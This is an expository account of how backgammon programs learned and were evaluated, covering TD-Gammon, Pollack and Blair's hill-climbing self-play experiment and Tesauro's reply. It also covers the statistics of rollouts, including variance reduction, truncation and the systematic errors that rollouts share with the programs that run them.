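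Tesauro's third argument was that chance makes the values easier to learn. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, so moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. The value of a backgammon position is an average over all future rolls, and a small change in the position usually affects the outcome of only a few of them. For example, if no held points are in the way, 15 of the 36 rolls hit a blot five spaces in front of an opposing checker, and 17 hit a blot six spaces in front. A smooth network can easily represent such small differences, and what it learns about one position is roughly right for similar ones. There are exceptions, such as moving the blot from six spaces away to seven, which cuts the number of hitting rolls from 17 to 6 because a single die can no longer reach it.

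Finally, simple rules help a lot in backgammon. Tesauro's networks learned rules such as "blots are bad" and "points are good" in their first few thousand games, and by then they already played better than a typical human beginner. A linear evaluation, a weighted sum like BKG's first one, can represent such rules. The networks learned the exceptions later. For instance, a player's 7-point is useful early in the game for blocking and as a landing place, but it becomes a liability once all the player's other checkers are home. Tesauro thought that the simple rules gave the network a good base for learning the exceptions. He doubted that simple rules would provide such a base in chess or Go, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on where the other pieces are.

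This last explanation came from examining what the networks had learned at each stage. The others were arguments based on the nature of the game, and Tesauro had not tested them, for example by training a network on backgammon with less randomness.

### Pollack and Blair's experiment

Pollack and Blair, at Brandeis University, agreed that backgammon was unusually suitable for self-play, and suspected that this made the learning method almost irrelevant. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that seem to help.

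Their network closely resembled one of Tesauro's. It had 197 inputs describing the raw board, including one that indicated whether the game had become a race, and 20 hidden units. A single output ranked the possible moves. All 3,980 weights started at zero. In each generation, the program did the following:

1. It copied the current network, the champion, and added a small random number to every weight to make a mutant.
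2. It played the mutant against the champion in pairs of games. Both games of a pair used the same dice rolls, but the players swapped places.
3. If the mutant won at least three games out of four, it moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the mutant's: new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × mutant. Otherwise the champion stayed as it was.

In the first version, any mutant that won more than half of its games replaced the champion completely. The networks improved quickly and then became mediocre, because it can take hundreds of games to tell two similar players apart and lucky mutants kept replacing better champions. If games were independent, a mutant as good as the champion would win at least three out of four 31% of the time. Using the same dice twice removes some of this luck, and moving the champion only 5% of the way toward a winning mutant limits the damage when the mutant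 is weaker. Performance still faltered after about 20,000 generations, so Pollack and Blair made the test harder as training went on, requiring five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. An equally good mutant would pass the first of these tests about 11% of the time and the second about 3.5%.

After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network from this work won about 45%. Ten repeats of the experiment, with the same timetable for making the test harder, produced only one competitive player. In a later version, the test became harder only when more than 15% of mutants were succeeding, and all ten runs worked.

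Pollack and Blair also tested whether it helped if the opponent improved along with the learner. For comparison, they used champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 as fixed opponents. The current champion and its mutant each played the same fixed opponent, and the current champion's weights changed only if the mutant won all its games and the current champion lost all of its own. The weakest opponent soon became too easy to beat for the learner to gain much, and the strongest was at first too hard to beat. Learning went better when the current champion was the opponent, which kept the chance of winning near 50%.

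### Mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair gave the name "mediocre stable state" to the trap that self-play seemed to have avoided. *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, by Blair and Pollack, explains it as a feedback loop, like the one that may have led TD-Gammon and JellyFish to steer towards certain kinds of game. A program that is slightly better at one kind of game, X, than at another, Y, steers towards X and specialises further, while its skill at Y goes untested. If both sides of a self-play game develop this way, nothing pushes either to change, although an outsider who could force the game into Y might win easily.

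In other games, the two sides can also settle into endless draws, or take turns losing by playing badly at the start. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes collusion, although they arise without any intention, because the two sides' habits reinforce each other.

They argued that backgammon makes such arrangements hard to keep up. Draws are impossible. While the sides are in contact, a hit can send checkers back to the start, so almost any position can eventually lead to almost any other. No single move can confine the rest of the game to the positions in X, and the dice keep disrupting attempts to stay there. A player who starts badly can still win, because the lead changes hands easily.

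Pollack and Blair took positions from the final champion's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. While the two sides were still in contact, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. A move by the trailing player could therefore still affect the result, and the program could learn from it. They contrasted this with Monopoly, which also uses dice but lets an early lead in property keep growing.

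These figures come from a single network of modest strength, and Pollack and Blair acknowledged that games between stronger players might turn around less often. The figures show only that backgammon games stay open. Pollack and Blair offered the link to mediocre stable states as a hypothesis, and they did not run the same experiment on a game without this property. The argument is weakest for rare positions. The dice can stop a program from playing only one broad style, but an extreme back game may still come up too rarely in self-play for the program to learn it.

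### Tesauro's reply

In an earlier conference paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair first called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success and judged their best players about as strong as Tesauro's 1992 networks. In their 1998 paper, they allowed that the method gave "some advantage" but still described the results as substantially similar. They had no direct comparison with the 1992 networks, because Tesauro had never tested those against Pubeval.

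In his 1998 reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro reports 10,000 games for each of three networks.

| Learning method | Hidden units | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing, Pollack and Blair | 20 | about 40%, at best 45% |
| Hill climbing, repeated by Tesauro | 20 | at best 41% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 10 | 50.7% |
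| Temporal-difference learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 40 | 60.2% |

The temporal-difference network was stronger than the hill climbers even with half as many hidden units. Tesauro estimated that with 20 hidden units, the two kinds of network differed by 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

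He suspected that hill climbing had learned only a linear evaluation. Pubeval uses two linear evaluations, one for races and one for everything else, so a network that had learned when the simple rules fail should beat it. This part of the argument is suggestive at best, because a program can lose for other reasons. Pollack and Blair's networks were poor at races, for example. From one test position, they needed almost 19 rolls to bear off all their checkers, while Pubeval needed 16.6.

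The weights were better evidence, because they were still very small when progress stopped in Tesauro's repeat of the experiment. The squashing function in each hidden unit is almost a straight line near zero, where σ(s) ≈ ½ + s/4. At s = 0.2, the line and the function both give 0.550 to three decimal places, but at s = 2 the line gives 1.0 and the function gives 0.88. A network whose weights are all very small therefore behaves almost like a linear one, however many hidden units it has.

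Tesauro concluded that Pollack and Blair's strong claims about why TD-Gammon worked were unwarranted. He was surprised that hill climbing worked at all, but his own experiment confirmed that it did. The exchange established that backgammon allows even a crude method to make real progress by self-play, and that temporal-difference learning improved a similar network much more. Both results fit Tesauro's earlier account of learning in stages, if hill climbing learned only the simple rules. The cause of the early progress remained uncertain because the dice, the certainty that a game will end, the frequent reversals and the strength of simple rules were present in every experiment.

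These explanations concerned how a program gets from random play to good play. Both sides measured the outcome against existing programs, such as Pubeval and Neurogammon, which nobody had trained to beat the networks they were facing. Pollack and Blair came close to testing exploitability when they trained networks against a fixed champion from generation 100,000, which is how one would build an exploiter. But they tested these networks against Pubeval and published no figures for how often the networks beat the champion.

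## How rollouts test a program's judgement

Games against other programs measure a program's overall strength, but they don't show which positions it misjudges. To find out what a single position is worth, players use a rollout, which plays the position out many times and averages the results. A program carries out a basic rollout like this:

1. It starts from the position and rolls the dice for the side to move.
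2. It chooses that side's move in its usual way, by comparing its evaluations of the legal moves.
3. It does the same for the other side, and continues turn by turn until the game ends.
4. It records the score, from 3 points for winning a backgammon to −3 for losing one.
5. It returns to the original position and plays again with new dice, and at the end it averages all the scores.

To compare two moves, the program rolls out the position after each. The scores come from the rules of backgammon, and the network affects them only through the moves it chooses during the rollout. The result of a rollout can therefore differ from the network's evaluation of the position.

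### From hand rollouts to programs

Players did rollouts by hand long before programs were good enough to help. In *Simulating Positions*, Heisman (1984) called this the best way to establish the equity of any position except a race. He advised playing in sets of 36 games, one for each possible first roll, with at least three sets for a close question. The same people had to play both sides equally well, with no money at stake, because anyone who rooted for one side would bias the result. If they realised halfway through that one side had been following the wrong plan, they had to throw out the earlier games.

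Kit Woolsey, the expert who had studied TD-Gammon's games, recalled in the online magazine GammOnLine (2000) that rolling out a hundred games by hand took several hours. Expert Backgammon, released shortly after Woolsey wrote an article on rollouts in 1991, was the first program to do this work. It used evaluation rules written by people and played at a decent intermediate level, but it could take more than an hour to roll out 1,296 games. By 2000, programs with neural networks played far better and could roll out several thousand games in a few minutes, provided they didn't look ahead.

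### How many games it takes

As in a series against a human opponent, the average of $n$ independent games has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single game's score. *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, a set of GNU Backgammon rollouts from about 2006, has the figures needed to work out $\sigma$ for games without the cube. After an opening 4-2 played 8/4 6/4, which makes the 4-point, the player wins a single game 36.83% of the time, a gammon 16.23% and a backgammon 0.74%. The losses are 33.78%, 11.87% and 0.55%. The average score is +0.1234 and the average squared score is 1.946, so

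$$\sigma = \sqrt{1.946 - 0.1234^2} \approx 1.39$$

A rollout of 1,296 games therefore has a standard error of 1.39/36, or about 0.039. One time in twenty, its result will be wrong by more than 0.076 through luck alone.

Woolsey first used Expert Backgammon to roll out all the opening plays 1,296 times each. For a 4-2, 13/9 13/11 came out slightly ahead of making the 4-point, which surprised him. He then ran more than 5,000 games, and making the 4-point came out considerably better. The program had played the positions the same way both times, so the first result was due to the luck of the dice.

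Such a fluke isn't very unlikely. Each play's result has its own standard error, so the difference between two independent results has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.055 here. If making the 4-point is really 0.10 better, the wrong play will finish ahead in about 3% of such comparisons, and Woolsey was making dozens of them. With 5,000 games for each play, the chance in each comparison falls to less than one in 5,000.

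Players often underestimated how much uncertainty remained. In 1994 Tom (chameleon), in *Rollouts of Opening Moves from Expert BG(2.1)*, passed on results from 27,216 games per play and described the statistical error as very small. The two best ways to play an opening 2-1 scored −0.005 and −0.008. By the formula above, this difference of 0.003 has a standard error of about 0.012, four times its size.

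Halving the standard error takes four times as many games, so close decisions need very long rollouts. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996), Tesauro and Galperin noted that candidate moves often differ by about 0.01. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.005, a plain rollout needs about 155,000 games for each move.

### Subtracting the luck

Most of the variation in the scores comes from the dice, and a program can estimate how lucky each roll was. Fredrik Dahl, the programmer of JellyFish, used this technique, called variance reduction, in version 2.0 of the program in early 1996.

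Take all values from one player's point of view. Let $x_t$ be the position before the $t$-th roll of a game, and let $V(x_t,d)$ be the network's estimate after the best play of roll $d$. If the dice show $d_t$, the luck of that roll is

$$L_t = V(x_t,d_t) - \sum_{d=1}^{21} p_d\,V(x_t,d)$$

where $p_d$ is again the probability of each roll. The sum is the average over everything the dice could have shown. When the game ends with score $G$, the program subtracts the total luck and records

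$$Z = G - \sum_t L_t$$

Montgomery (2000), in *Variance Reduction*, works through a position with at most two rolls left. Blue wins immediately by rolling a double, with probability 1/6. Otherwise White wins by bearing off a last checker, but fails to do so a quarter of the time. Blue's chance of winning is therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%. A double raises that chance to 100%, so its luck is +62.5. Any other roll lowers it to 25%, so its luck is −12.5. If White then fails to bear off, Blue's chance rises from 25% to 100%, for a luck of +75. If White succeeds, it falls to 0%, for a luck of −25.

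| What happens | Result for Blue | Total luck | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls a double | 100 | +62.5 | 37.5 |
| Blue doesn't, White fails | 100 | −12.5 + 75 = +62.5 | 37.5 |
| Blue doesn't, White bears off | 0 | −12.5 − 25 = −37.5 | 37.5 |

With perfect estimates of luck, a single game gives the exact answer whatever the dice do.

Many players didn't trust the method at first. Dahl kept the details secret for competitive reasons, and the manual said only that the program compensated for the luck of the rolls. The program had to use its own evaluations to do this, and people were running rollouts because they doubted those evaluations.

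Bad evaluations do not bias the result, however. Before the dice land, the expected luck of the next roll is

$$\sum_d p_d V(x_t,d) - \sum_d p_d V(x_t,d) = 0$$

for any function $V$, including a terrible one. The program subtracts quantities that each average zero, so the average of $Z$ is the same as the average of $G$. Montgomery demonstrated this by reversing the sign of every luck value in the example. A win for Blue then counts as 162.5 and a loss as −37.5, and the average is 0.375 × 162.5 − 0.625 × 37.5 = 37.5, as before. The scores are twice as spread out as in a plain rollout, though, so the reversed method needs four times as many games.

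This works only if the program measures luck against the average over all rolls. In an example from Zare (2000), a program evaluates a position at 0.2, but half the rolls lead to +1 and half to −1. The average outcome is 0, so the luck is +1 or −1, which averages 0. If the program measured luck against its evaluation of 0.2 instead, the luck would be +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2 and would bias the result.

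Rearranging the formula shows what is left after the luck is gone. Write $A_t$ for the average before roll $t$ and $V_t$ for the estimate after the play. For a game that ends on roll $T$, the last estimate equals the score, and

$$Z = A_1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(A_{t+1} - V_t)$$

The first term, $A_1$, is the program's estimate of the starting position with one turn of look-ahead. Each later term corrects an earlier estimate and is the difference between the estimate after a play and the average estimate one roll later. GNU Backgammon's manual notes that cancelling luck and correcting earlier evaluations are the same calculation seen in two ways. If the network overrates every unfinished position by 0.2, then $A_1$ is 0.2 too high, but the corrections over the rest of the game add up to −0.2 on average.

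The remaining randomness comes only from the network's inconsistencies from one turn to the next, which are small in a good network. Montgomery says that 100 adjusted games are typically about as accurate as 2,500 plain ones. This requires the luck estimates to remove 96% of the variance, which reduces $\sigma$ from 1.39 to about 0.28. The standard error is then 0.28/√100 = 0.028, the same as 1.39/√2,500. In the GNU Backgammon rollouts, 46,656 adjusted games per play gave a standard error below 0.001. The same number of plain games would have given 0.0064, so matching the rollouts' accuracy would have taken more than forty times as many plain games.

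The benefit depends on how well the program evaluates the position. Even rough estimates help, because knowing that hitting is usually good and failing to enter from the bar is usually bad is enough. In *Rollouts*, Zare (2002) puts the saving at a factor of 10 or more in positions the program evaluates well and perhaps only 3 in others. In Jacobs and Montgomery's published exchange on the method, Montgomery even reports a strange position that JellyFish 2.0 evaluated very badly, where the adjusted scores varied more than the plain ones. The user can see when this happens, because the program reports a larger standard error.

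To reduce variance, the program has to evaluate all 21 rolls at every turn, which is slow, but a program that looks ahead has to do most of this work anyway. Variance reduction therefore made it practical to run rollouts at the stronger settings, where fewer games are possible in the same time. Dahl's *Variance reduction for Markov chain processes using state space evaluation for control variates* (2001) later described the general technique for other simulations. In a simple model of combat, it cut the variance by a factor of more than 80, after allowing for the extra computation.

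### Controlling the dice and stopping early

When a program compares two moves, it can use the same dice rolls for both. With these duplicate dice, the scores of each pair of games tend to rise and fall together. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs only half as many games. Duplicate dice introduce no bias, but they often help little. After two different opening moves, for example, the games soon diverge, and a good roll in one may be bad in the other. Woolsey found that duplicate dice helped when a few particular rolls were critical.

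A program can also make every first roll come up equally often. It can start with each combination of the dice once in 36 games, and cover every combination of the first two rolls in 36 × 36 = 1,296 games, which is why rollouts of that length are so common. Dahl (1995), in *Rollout Techniques*, thought the method overrated. For the opening position, covering the first two rolls removed only about 3% of the random error, since most of the luck comes later.

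Dahl had gone further in his hand rollouts. He used a separate deck of 36 cards for each turn, with one card for every combination of the dice. He shuffled each deck and drew from it without replacement, so that over 36 games each roll came up exactly once on every turn. This worked well in races, where a double six is always good, but less well in the middle of a game, where its value depends on what has already happened. The main drawback of such methods is that the program has to complete the cycle. If the user stops it halfway, some first rolls have come up too often, and Zare warned that this can distort the result significantly.

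Truncation saves much more time. The program stops each game after a fixed number of rolls and uses the network's evaluation of the position reached as the score. It has fewer moves to make, and less luck has built up by the time it stops. Zare estimated that this sometimes cuts the time by a factor of 50. But errors in the final evaluations directly affect the result, and playing more games won't remove them.

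Dahl tested truncation on a move he had got wrong in an online game against Woolsey, where he played 16/6 when the right move was 24/14.

| Where each game stopped | Equity of 24/14 | Equity of 16/6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 roll | +0.003 | −0.084 | 0.087 |
| After 4 rolls | −0.029 | −0.131 | 0.102 |
| After 7 rolls | −0.055 | −0.167 | 0.112 |
| At the end of the game | −0.077 | −0.194 | 0.117 |

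Each truncated rollout took 3 minutes and each full one about an hour. The longer the games ran, the worse both moves looked, but the difference between them changed much less. Here too, errors that affect both moves cancel when the moves are compared, so truncation is much safer for choosing a move than for a cube decision. Zare advised against stopping after a fixed number of rolls in cube decisions, because the results could be unacceptably biased even in simple positions.

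Large surveys may have to use fast settings without look-ahead. In *Rollouts of Opening Replies*, Keith compared 2,218 ways of playing the second roll of the game. GNU Backgammon played 2,592 games for each, without look-ahead, and stopped each game after 16 or 17 rolls. The standard error was about 0.002, and Keith estimated that the strongest settings might have taken a thousand times as long to reach the same standard error.

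A program can safely stop early when the game reaches its bearoff database, a table of exact values for endgame positions. GNU Backgammon's larger table gives the chance of winning with no error, so stopping there saves time and removes some luck as well. (The value of the doubling cube is a separate matter.)

### What the average is an average of

With enough games, a rollout converges on the position's equity when the program plays both sides at the rollout's settings. Zare calls this the rollout limit. It can differ from the equity under perfect play, which is what players usually want to know.

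The gap comes from the program's mistakes. If $E^*$ is the equity under perfect play, the rollout limit is

$$E_{\text{rollout}} = E^* + e_{\text{opponent}} - e_{\text{player}}$$

where each $e$ is the average equity that side loses through errors for the rest of the game. Suppose the player has a difficult position and loses 0.10 on average, while the opponent has easy moves and loses only 0.02. The rollout will then rate the position 0.08 too low, however many games the program plays. If both sides lose 0.10, the result is right even though the program plays badly. The standard error printed beside the result covers only the luck and contains no allowance for $e_{\text{opponent}} - e_{\text{player}}$, the systematic error.

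The best move can therefore depend on which program runs the rollout. Montgomery reports that 24/21 13/7 was the correct way to play an opening 6-3 against Expert Backgammon. In the later GNU Backgammon rollouts, that move loses 0.04 compared with the best one. It could be right against Expert Backgammon but wrong against stronger players.

### Why a rollout can correct the program that runs it

A rollout can reveal a program's mistakes even though it plays the extra games with the same flawed network. A network that overrates every move in a position by the same amount may still play that position well. Look-ahead carries this error into its scores, but a full rollout doesn't, because its scores are the results of finished games.

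A rollout also reaches consequences that look-ahead misses. Suppose a move looks attractive but will force the player to break up a strong home board five turns later. A search two turns deep stops too soon to detect the problem. In the rollout, the program eventually has to break the board and loses more games as a result, which lowers the move's average score even if the program didn't foresee the problem.

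If the program then chooses the move with the best rollout, it will usually play better than it did before. Let $\pi$ be its ordinary way of choosing moves, and let $Q(x,m)$ be the average score if it makes move $m$ in position $x$ and both sides follow $\pi$ afterwards. A rollout estimates $Q(x,m)$. If $m_0$ is the move the program would ordinarily make and $m^*$ is the move with the highest $Q$, then

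$$Q(x,m^*) \ge Q(x,m_0)$$

Making $m^*$ once and then returning to $\pi$ can't lower the average score against an opponent who plays $\pi$. The same is true on every later turn, so a player who chooses every move this way does at least as well against $\pi$ as $\pi$ does against itself. Computer scientists call this policy improvement.

The argument guarantees an improvement only if the program knows $Q$ exactly and the opponent plays $\pi$. A real rollout only estimates $Q$, and a different opponent, such as an exploiter trained to beat the program, might steer the game into positions where both the program and its rollouts are wrong.

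Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, described an early program that chose its moves by rollout and won 75% of its games against the evaluation it had started with. He warned that the method works only if the evaluation isn't "coherently flawed" in a way that makes the program overlook an important strategy. If a position is good only for a player who follows a certain plan, and the program never follows it, the rollouts will undervalue the position.

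### Tesauro and Galperin's experiment

In their 1996 paper, Tesauro and Galperin measured how much a program gains by choosing each move with a rollout. Telling the legal moves apart could take 10,000 simulated games per move. They cut this to several tens of thousands of games in total by dropping a move during the rollout once it was very unlikely to be the best or was practically equal to the current best. Each game lasted another 25 to 30 moves, so choosing one move by rollout required about a million ordinary move decisions. They ran the rollouts on IBM supercomputers, typically using 16 to 32 processors in parallel.

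Full rollouts at this speed required very simple base players. One played at random, and the other three, Lin-1, Lin-2 and Lin-3, were networks without hidden units, trained on expert moves. Lin-1 used only the raw board and played like a weak intermediate player. Lin-2 was the same network, weakened with random noise to roughly the level of a human beginner. Lin-3 had a few extra inputs about the chance of a checker being hit.

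Two stronger networks, with 10 and 80 hidden units, had learned by self-play. The larger was TD-Gammon 2.1 without look-ahead. Both were at least a hundred times slower than the simple networks, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped rollouts after 11 rolls with the smaller network and 7 with the larger. They tried a thorough version of these rollouts and a faster one that eliminated candidate moves sooner.

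The players were graded on about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon 2.1, again without look-ahead, had rolled out every legal move. The table gives the average equity lost per move.

| Base player | Lost without rollouts | Lost with rollouts | Reduction | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times | not reported |
| Lin-1 | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times | 5 |
| Lin-2 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times | 5 |
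| Lin-3 | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 times | 10 |
| 10 hidden units, fast | 0.0152 | 0.00433 | 3.5 times | 9 |
| 10 hidden units, thorough | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 times | 25 |
| 80 hidden units, fast | 0.0120 | 0.00269 | 4.5 times | 18 |
| 80 hidden units, thorough | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 times | 65 |

For comparison, TD-Gammon 2.1 with one turn of look-ahead lost 0.00843 per move. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006. If so, all the truncated rollout players were better than any human at moving the checkers, though the program did not yet use rollouts for the doubling cube. The size of the gain surprised Tesauro and Galperin, since the theory guarantees an improvement but not its size.

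The grading favours TD-Gammon, because its own rollouts supplied the correct answers. If it misplayed a type of position in those rollouts, the test could count the same misjudgement as right. Tesauro and Galperin themselves advised treating the result for 80 hidden units with some suspicion.

The simple networks give cleaner evidence, because they also played complete games against TD-Gammon 2.1 without look-ahead. On their own, Lin-1, Lin-2 and Lin-3 lost 0.52, 0.65 and 0.32 points per game. When they chose their moves by rollout, Lin-1 and Lin-2 lost only 0.01 and 0.02, and Lin-3 won 0.04. The rollout results have a standard error of about 0.02, so Lin-3's win is not conclusive, but all three networks improved by far too much for it to be luck. Rollouts made beginner-level networks play about as well as TD-Gammon without any further training. Playing 5,000 games at 10 seconds a move took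 about 350 hours on 32 processors.

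## What rollouts found wrong, and where rollouts are wrong themselves

By 2001, players could use a program's rollouts to check the same program's evaluations. Kit Woolsey did this regularly with Snowie. After an online match, he had Snowie analyse every move with two turns of look-ahead, and he usually accepted its list of his mistakes. When he doubted an entry, he rolled the position out. Most of these rollouts agreed with Snowie's evaluation. *When God is Wrong* (Woolsey, 2001) collects 21 exceptions from a few weeks of matches (17 checker plays and four cube decisions). Most came from ordinary positions.

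### Two reversals in full

Woolsey wanted quick answers, so he used only 72 games per play, with variance reduction and one turn of look-ahead. He left out the cube and let the games run until they reached the bearoff database. He estimated that 72 such games were worth 1,000 to 1,500 plain ones, and the 95% margin on each result was usually below 0.05.

In one position, Blue had a 5-2 to play while White had a checker on the bar. Each side was trying to hold the other behind a prime, and Blue could no longer keep all six points of his. The simple play, 9/2, covered a blot on the 2-point and kept five of the six. The alternative, 8/3 5/3, made the 3-point but left the blot exposed, and a hit there would have been a disaster. Backgammon players call a play like the second one "pure", because it puts the checkers where they will block best if nothing goes wrong.

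In another position, Blue had a 6-3 to play. He could hit a blot on his 1-point with 10/1*, hoping to win a gammon, or quietly bring a rear checker out with 21/15 10/7. The hit was risky because White might hit back, and then even a small roll might force Blue to break up his prime.

| Play | Snowie's evaluation | Rollout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-2: 8/3 5/3 | +0.473 | +0.139 | −0.334 |
| 5-2: 9/2 | +0.264 | +0.197 | −0.067 |
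| 6-3: 10/1* | +0.921 | +0.858 | −0.063 |
| 6-3: 21/15 10/7 | +0.914 | +1.052 | +0.138 |

If each result has a margin of 0.05, the difference between two results has a margin of about 0.07. The rollout of the 5-2 therefore doesn't prove that 9/2 is better, since its lead of 0.058 could be luck. But Snowie had put 8/3 5/3 ahead by 0.209, and luck can't explain a swing of 0.267. The result for the 6-3 is clearer, because Snowie rated the two plays almost equal and would have hit, while the rollout put the hit 0.194 behind.

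In 12 of the 17 checker plays, the rollout separated the moves by less than 0.07, so some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. Woolsey also picked out the rollouts that disagreed with Snowie, and such a selection will include some in which the dice happened to favour his own choice. The collection is good evidence that Snowie made large errors in normal positions, but it doesn't show how often.

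### Timing, primes and a bias towards the program's own opinion

Woolsey traced some of the errors to Snowie's tendency to misjudge timing, which is how long a player can keep a good structure before running out of other moves and having to break it up. On two consecutive turns of one game, Snowie rated making the 1-point above holding a five-point prime. The second time, it rated the 1-point higher by 0.990 to 0.881, but the prime came out ahead in the rollout by 0.928 to 0.888. According to Woolsey, Snowie had underestimated how likely White's position was to collapse if Blue simply waited.

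A few months later, Woolsey (2001), in *A Whopper of a Game*, found the same weakness using better rollouts, with 360 games per position and two turns of look-ahead. He had accepted a double with two checkers on the bar against a home board with four points made. His position looked desperate, but four of White's checkers were trapped behind his blockade. Snowie evaluated his position at −0.761 without the cube and rated the take a huge blunder, while the rollout gave −0.425, a very clear take. Earlier in the same game, with the same blockade in place, Snowie had put White's equity at +0.512, compared with +0.375 in the rollout.

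The pattern doesn't cover every case. In the 5-2 above, Snowie had overrated the pure play, and Woolsey had no explanation for several other positions. He guessed that the network misjudged one of them because White didn't hold the 6-point, as both sides do in most of the positions it would have trained on.

Like Galperin, Woolsey warned that rollouts tend to agree with the program's evaluation, because the program plays out each position using the moves it already rates highest. He therefore paid most attention when a rollout contradicted the evaluation. Agreement is weaker evidence, and some of the evaluations that the rollouts confirmed may also have been wrong.

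### Errors that more games don't remove

*Re: Bug in rollout?* (Heled, 2020) reproduces a clear example of systematic error from the GNU Backgammon developers' mailing list. Øystein Schønning-Johansen had set up a race that player X was almost certain to lose. X still had all fifteen checkers, seven of them on the 7-point, and had to bear one off to avoid losing a gammon. The opponent had 13 checkers left. In a rollout of 1,296 games without look-ahead, X's chance of losing a gammon was 14.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. With two turns of look-ahead, it was 2.8%.

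Schønning-Johansen had expected about 15% and suspected a bug in the second rollout, but the first was wrong. X will almost certainly bear off a checker within five rolls, so the opponent has four rolls to remove 13 checkers. An ordinary roll removes at most two and a double at most four, so at least three of the four rolls must be doubles. The chance of this is about 4 × (1/6)³, or 1.9%. Michel (2020), replying in the same thread, allowed for the doubles X might roll and reduced the estimate to about 1%. The first rollout's estimate was therefore about 14 percentage points too high, more than 17 times its standard error.

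When Schønning-Johansen looked at the games, he found that the program had brought X's checkers home very badly. The opponent only had to bear off, so it had little chance to make mistakes that might have offset X's. Michel pointed out that such a stack would never occur in real play and was unlikely to occur in training. A larger bearoff database would help, but if the network overrated positions just outside the database, the program would hold a checker back to stay outside it. Berliner had found this edge effect in BKG.

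JellyFish had a similar fault in positions that do occur. In GammOnLine, Woolsey described Kent Goulding's discovery that it sometimes failed to bear off a checker when it should have. The older Expert Backgammon played these endings much better. The fault mattered most in close races where one side's checkers had already piled up on the low points. That side had little left to misplay, so JellyFish made its mistakes when playing the other side, which made the other side's position look worse than it was. Later versions of JellyFish used an accurate database instead.

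Back games were harder to fix. Woolsey found that the programs of 2000 played the early stages surprisingly well but floundered once the defender had hit the late shot. The defender then has to trap the hit checker and bring the other checkers home around it, which takes many careful moves, while the opponent may spend much of this time on the bar with nothing to decide. If a program plays the trapping side badly, its rollouts will undervalue back games.

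Zare used this kind of imbalance to test the programs. In his position, Black had to contain a single checker and White had almost no decisions to make, so the better a program played, the higher Black's equity should have been. He compared ten rollouts, five of which appear here with their 95% margins.

| Program | Turns of look-ahead | Games | Black's equity without the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
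| JellyFish | 1 | 9,000 | 0.464 ± 0.004 |
| Snowie 3 | 0 | 21,600 | 0.505 ± 0.013 |
| Snowie 3, few candidate moves | 1 | 1,440 | 0.496 ± 0.008 |
| Snowie 3, many candidate moves | 1 | 1,440 | 0.509 ± 0.008 |
| Snowie 3, many candidate moves | 2 | 360 | 0.537 ± 0.016 |

JellyFish's result has the smallest margin and is probably the least accurate. Players already knew that JellyFish had trouble containing checkers. The Snowie rollouts with two turns of look-ahead all gave Black a better result than those with one, although Snowie without look-ahead did better than Zare had expected.

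Apart from luck, each of these figures is a lower bound on Black's true equity. Zare drew the practical rule that White should decline a double if any rollout of such a position favors declining. A rollout that favors taking doesn't establish that White should take. The highest estimate of Black's equity after a double and a take was 0.930, just under the 1 point White loses by declining. Taking therefore seemed correct, but perfect play by Black might have raised the figure above 1.

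### Why comparing two plays is safer than valuing one position

When Woolsey first got Expert Backgammon, he compared its rollouts with those of a slightly weaker program he had written himself. Even in simple holding games, where a player keeps a defensive point and waits for a shot, their equities sometimes differed by 0.100. At least one of the programs was badly misplaying one side, and he couldn't easily tell where. The rollouts were still generally reliable for choosing between two plays that led to similar positions, because a program makes much the same mistakes after both and these cancel in the comparison, as a network's evaluation errors do. The mistakes don't cancel in a cube decision, where an error of 0.10 can turn a comfortable take into a pass.

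According to the GNU Backgammon manual, errors in the final evaluations also partly cancel within a single truncated rollout, because the games stop in many different positions. This only works for errors that vary from position to position. If the network undervalues every version of a certain back game, its evaluations of all the games that stop in one will be wrong in the same direction.

The errors also don't cancel when two plays lead to different kinds of game. Zare was willing to use truncated rollouts to choose between two ways of splitting the rear checkers on the first move, but not to decide whether to hit. The errors were far apart for the 6-3 in Woolsey's collection, where the rollout lowered the value of the hit by 0.063 and raised the value of the quiet play by 0.138.

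### What a later program overturned

Walter Trice began writing *Backgammon Boot Camp* in 2001 and relied on Snowie 3, then the best program available. Fortuitous Press's errata page for the book lists all 26 positions in which eXtreme Gammon 2 later contradicted the printed answer. Fifteen of them come from the chapter on back games. Those fifteen errors average 0.053, compared with 0.030 for the other eleven, and include seven of the ten errors of at least 0.04.

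Eight of the fifteen were cube decisions. In all eight, the player with the back game turned out to be stronger than Snowie's results had shown:

- In four positions, the opponent shouldn't have doubled.
- In three, the player with the back game should have accepted the double instead of declining it.
- In one, the player with the back game had already hit the shot, and the opponent should have declined a double instead of accepting it.

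The last of these was the largest of the 26 errors, at 0.169, and Trice had called Snowie's answer "very surprising" at the time. All eight errors favoured the same side, which would be unlikely if luck had caused them. One would expect such errors from a program that plays badly after the late hit, as Woolsey had described.

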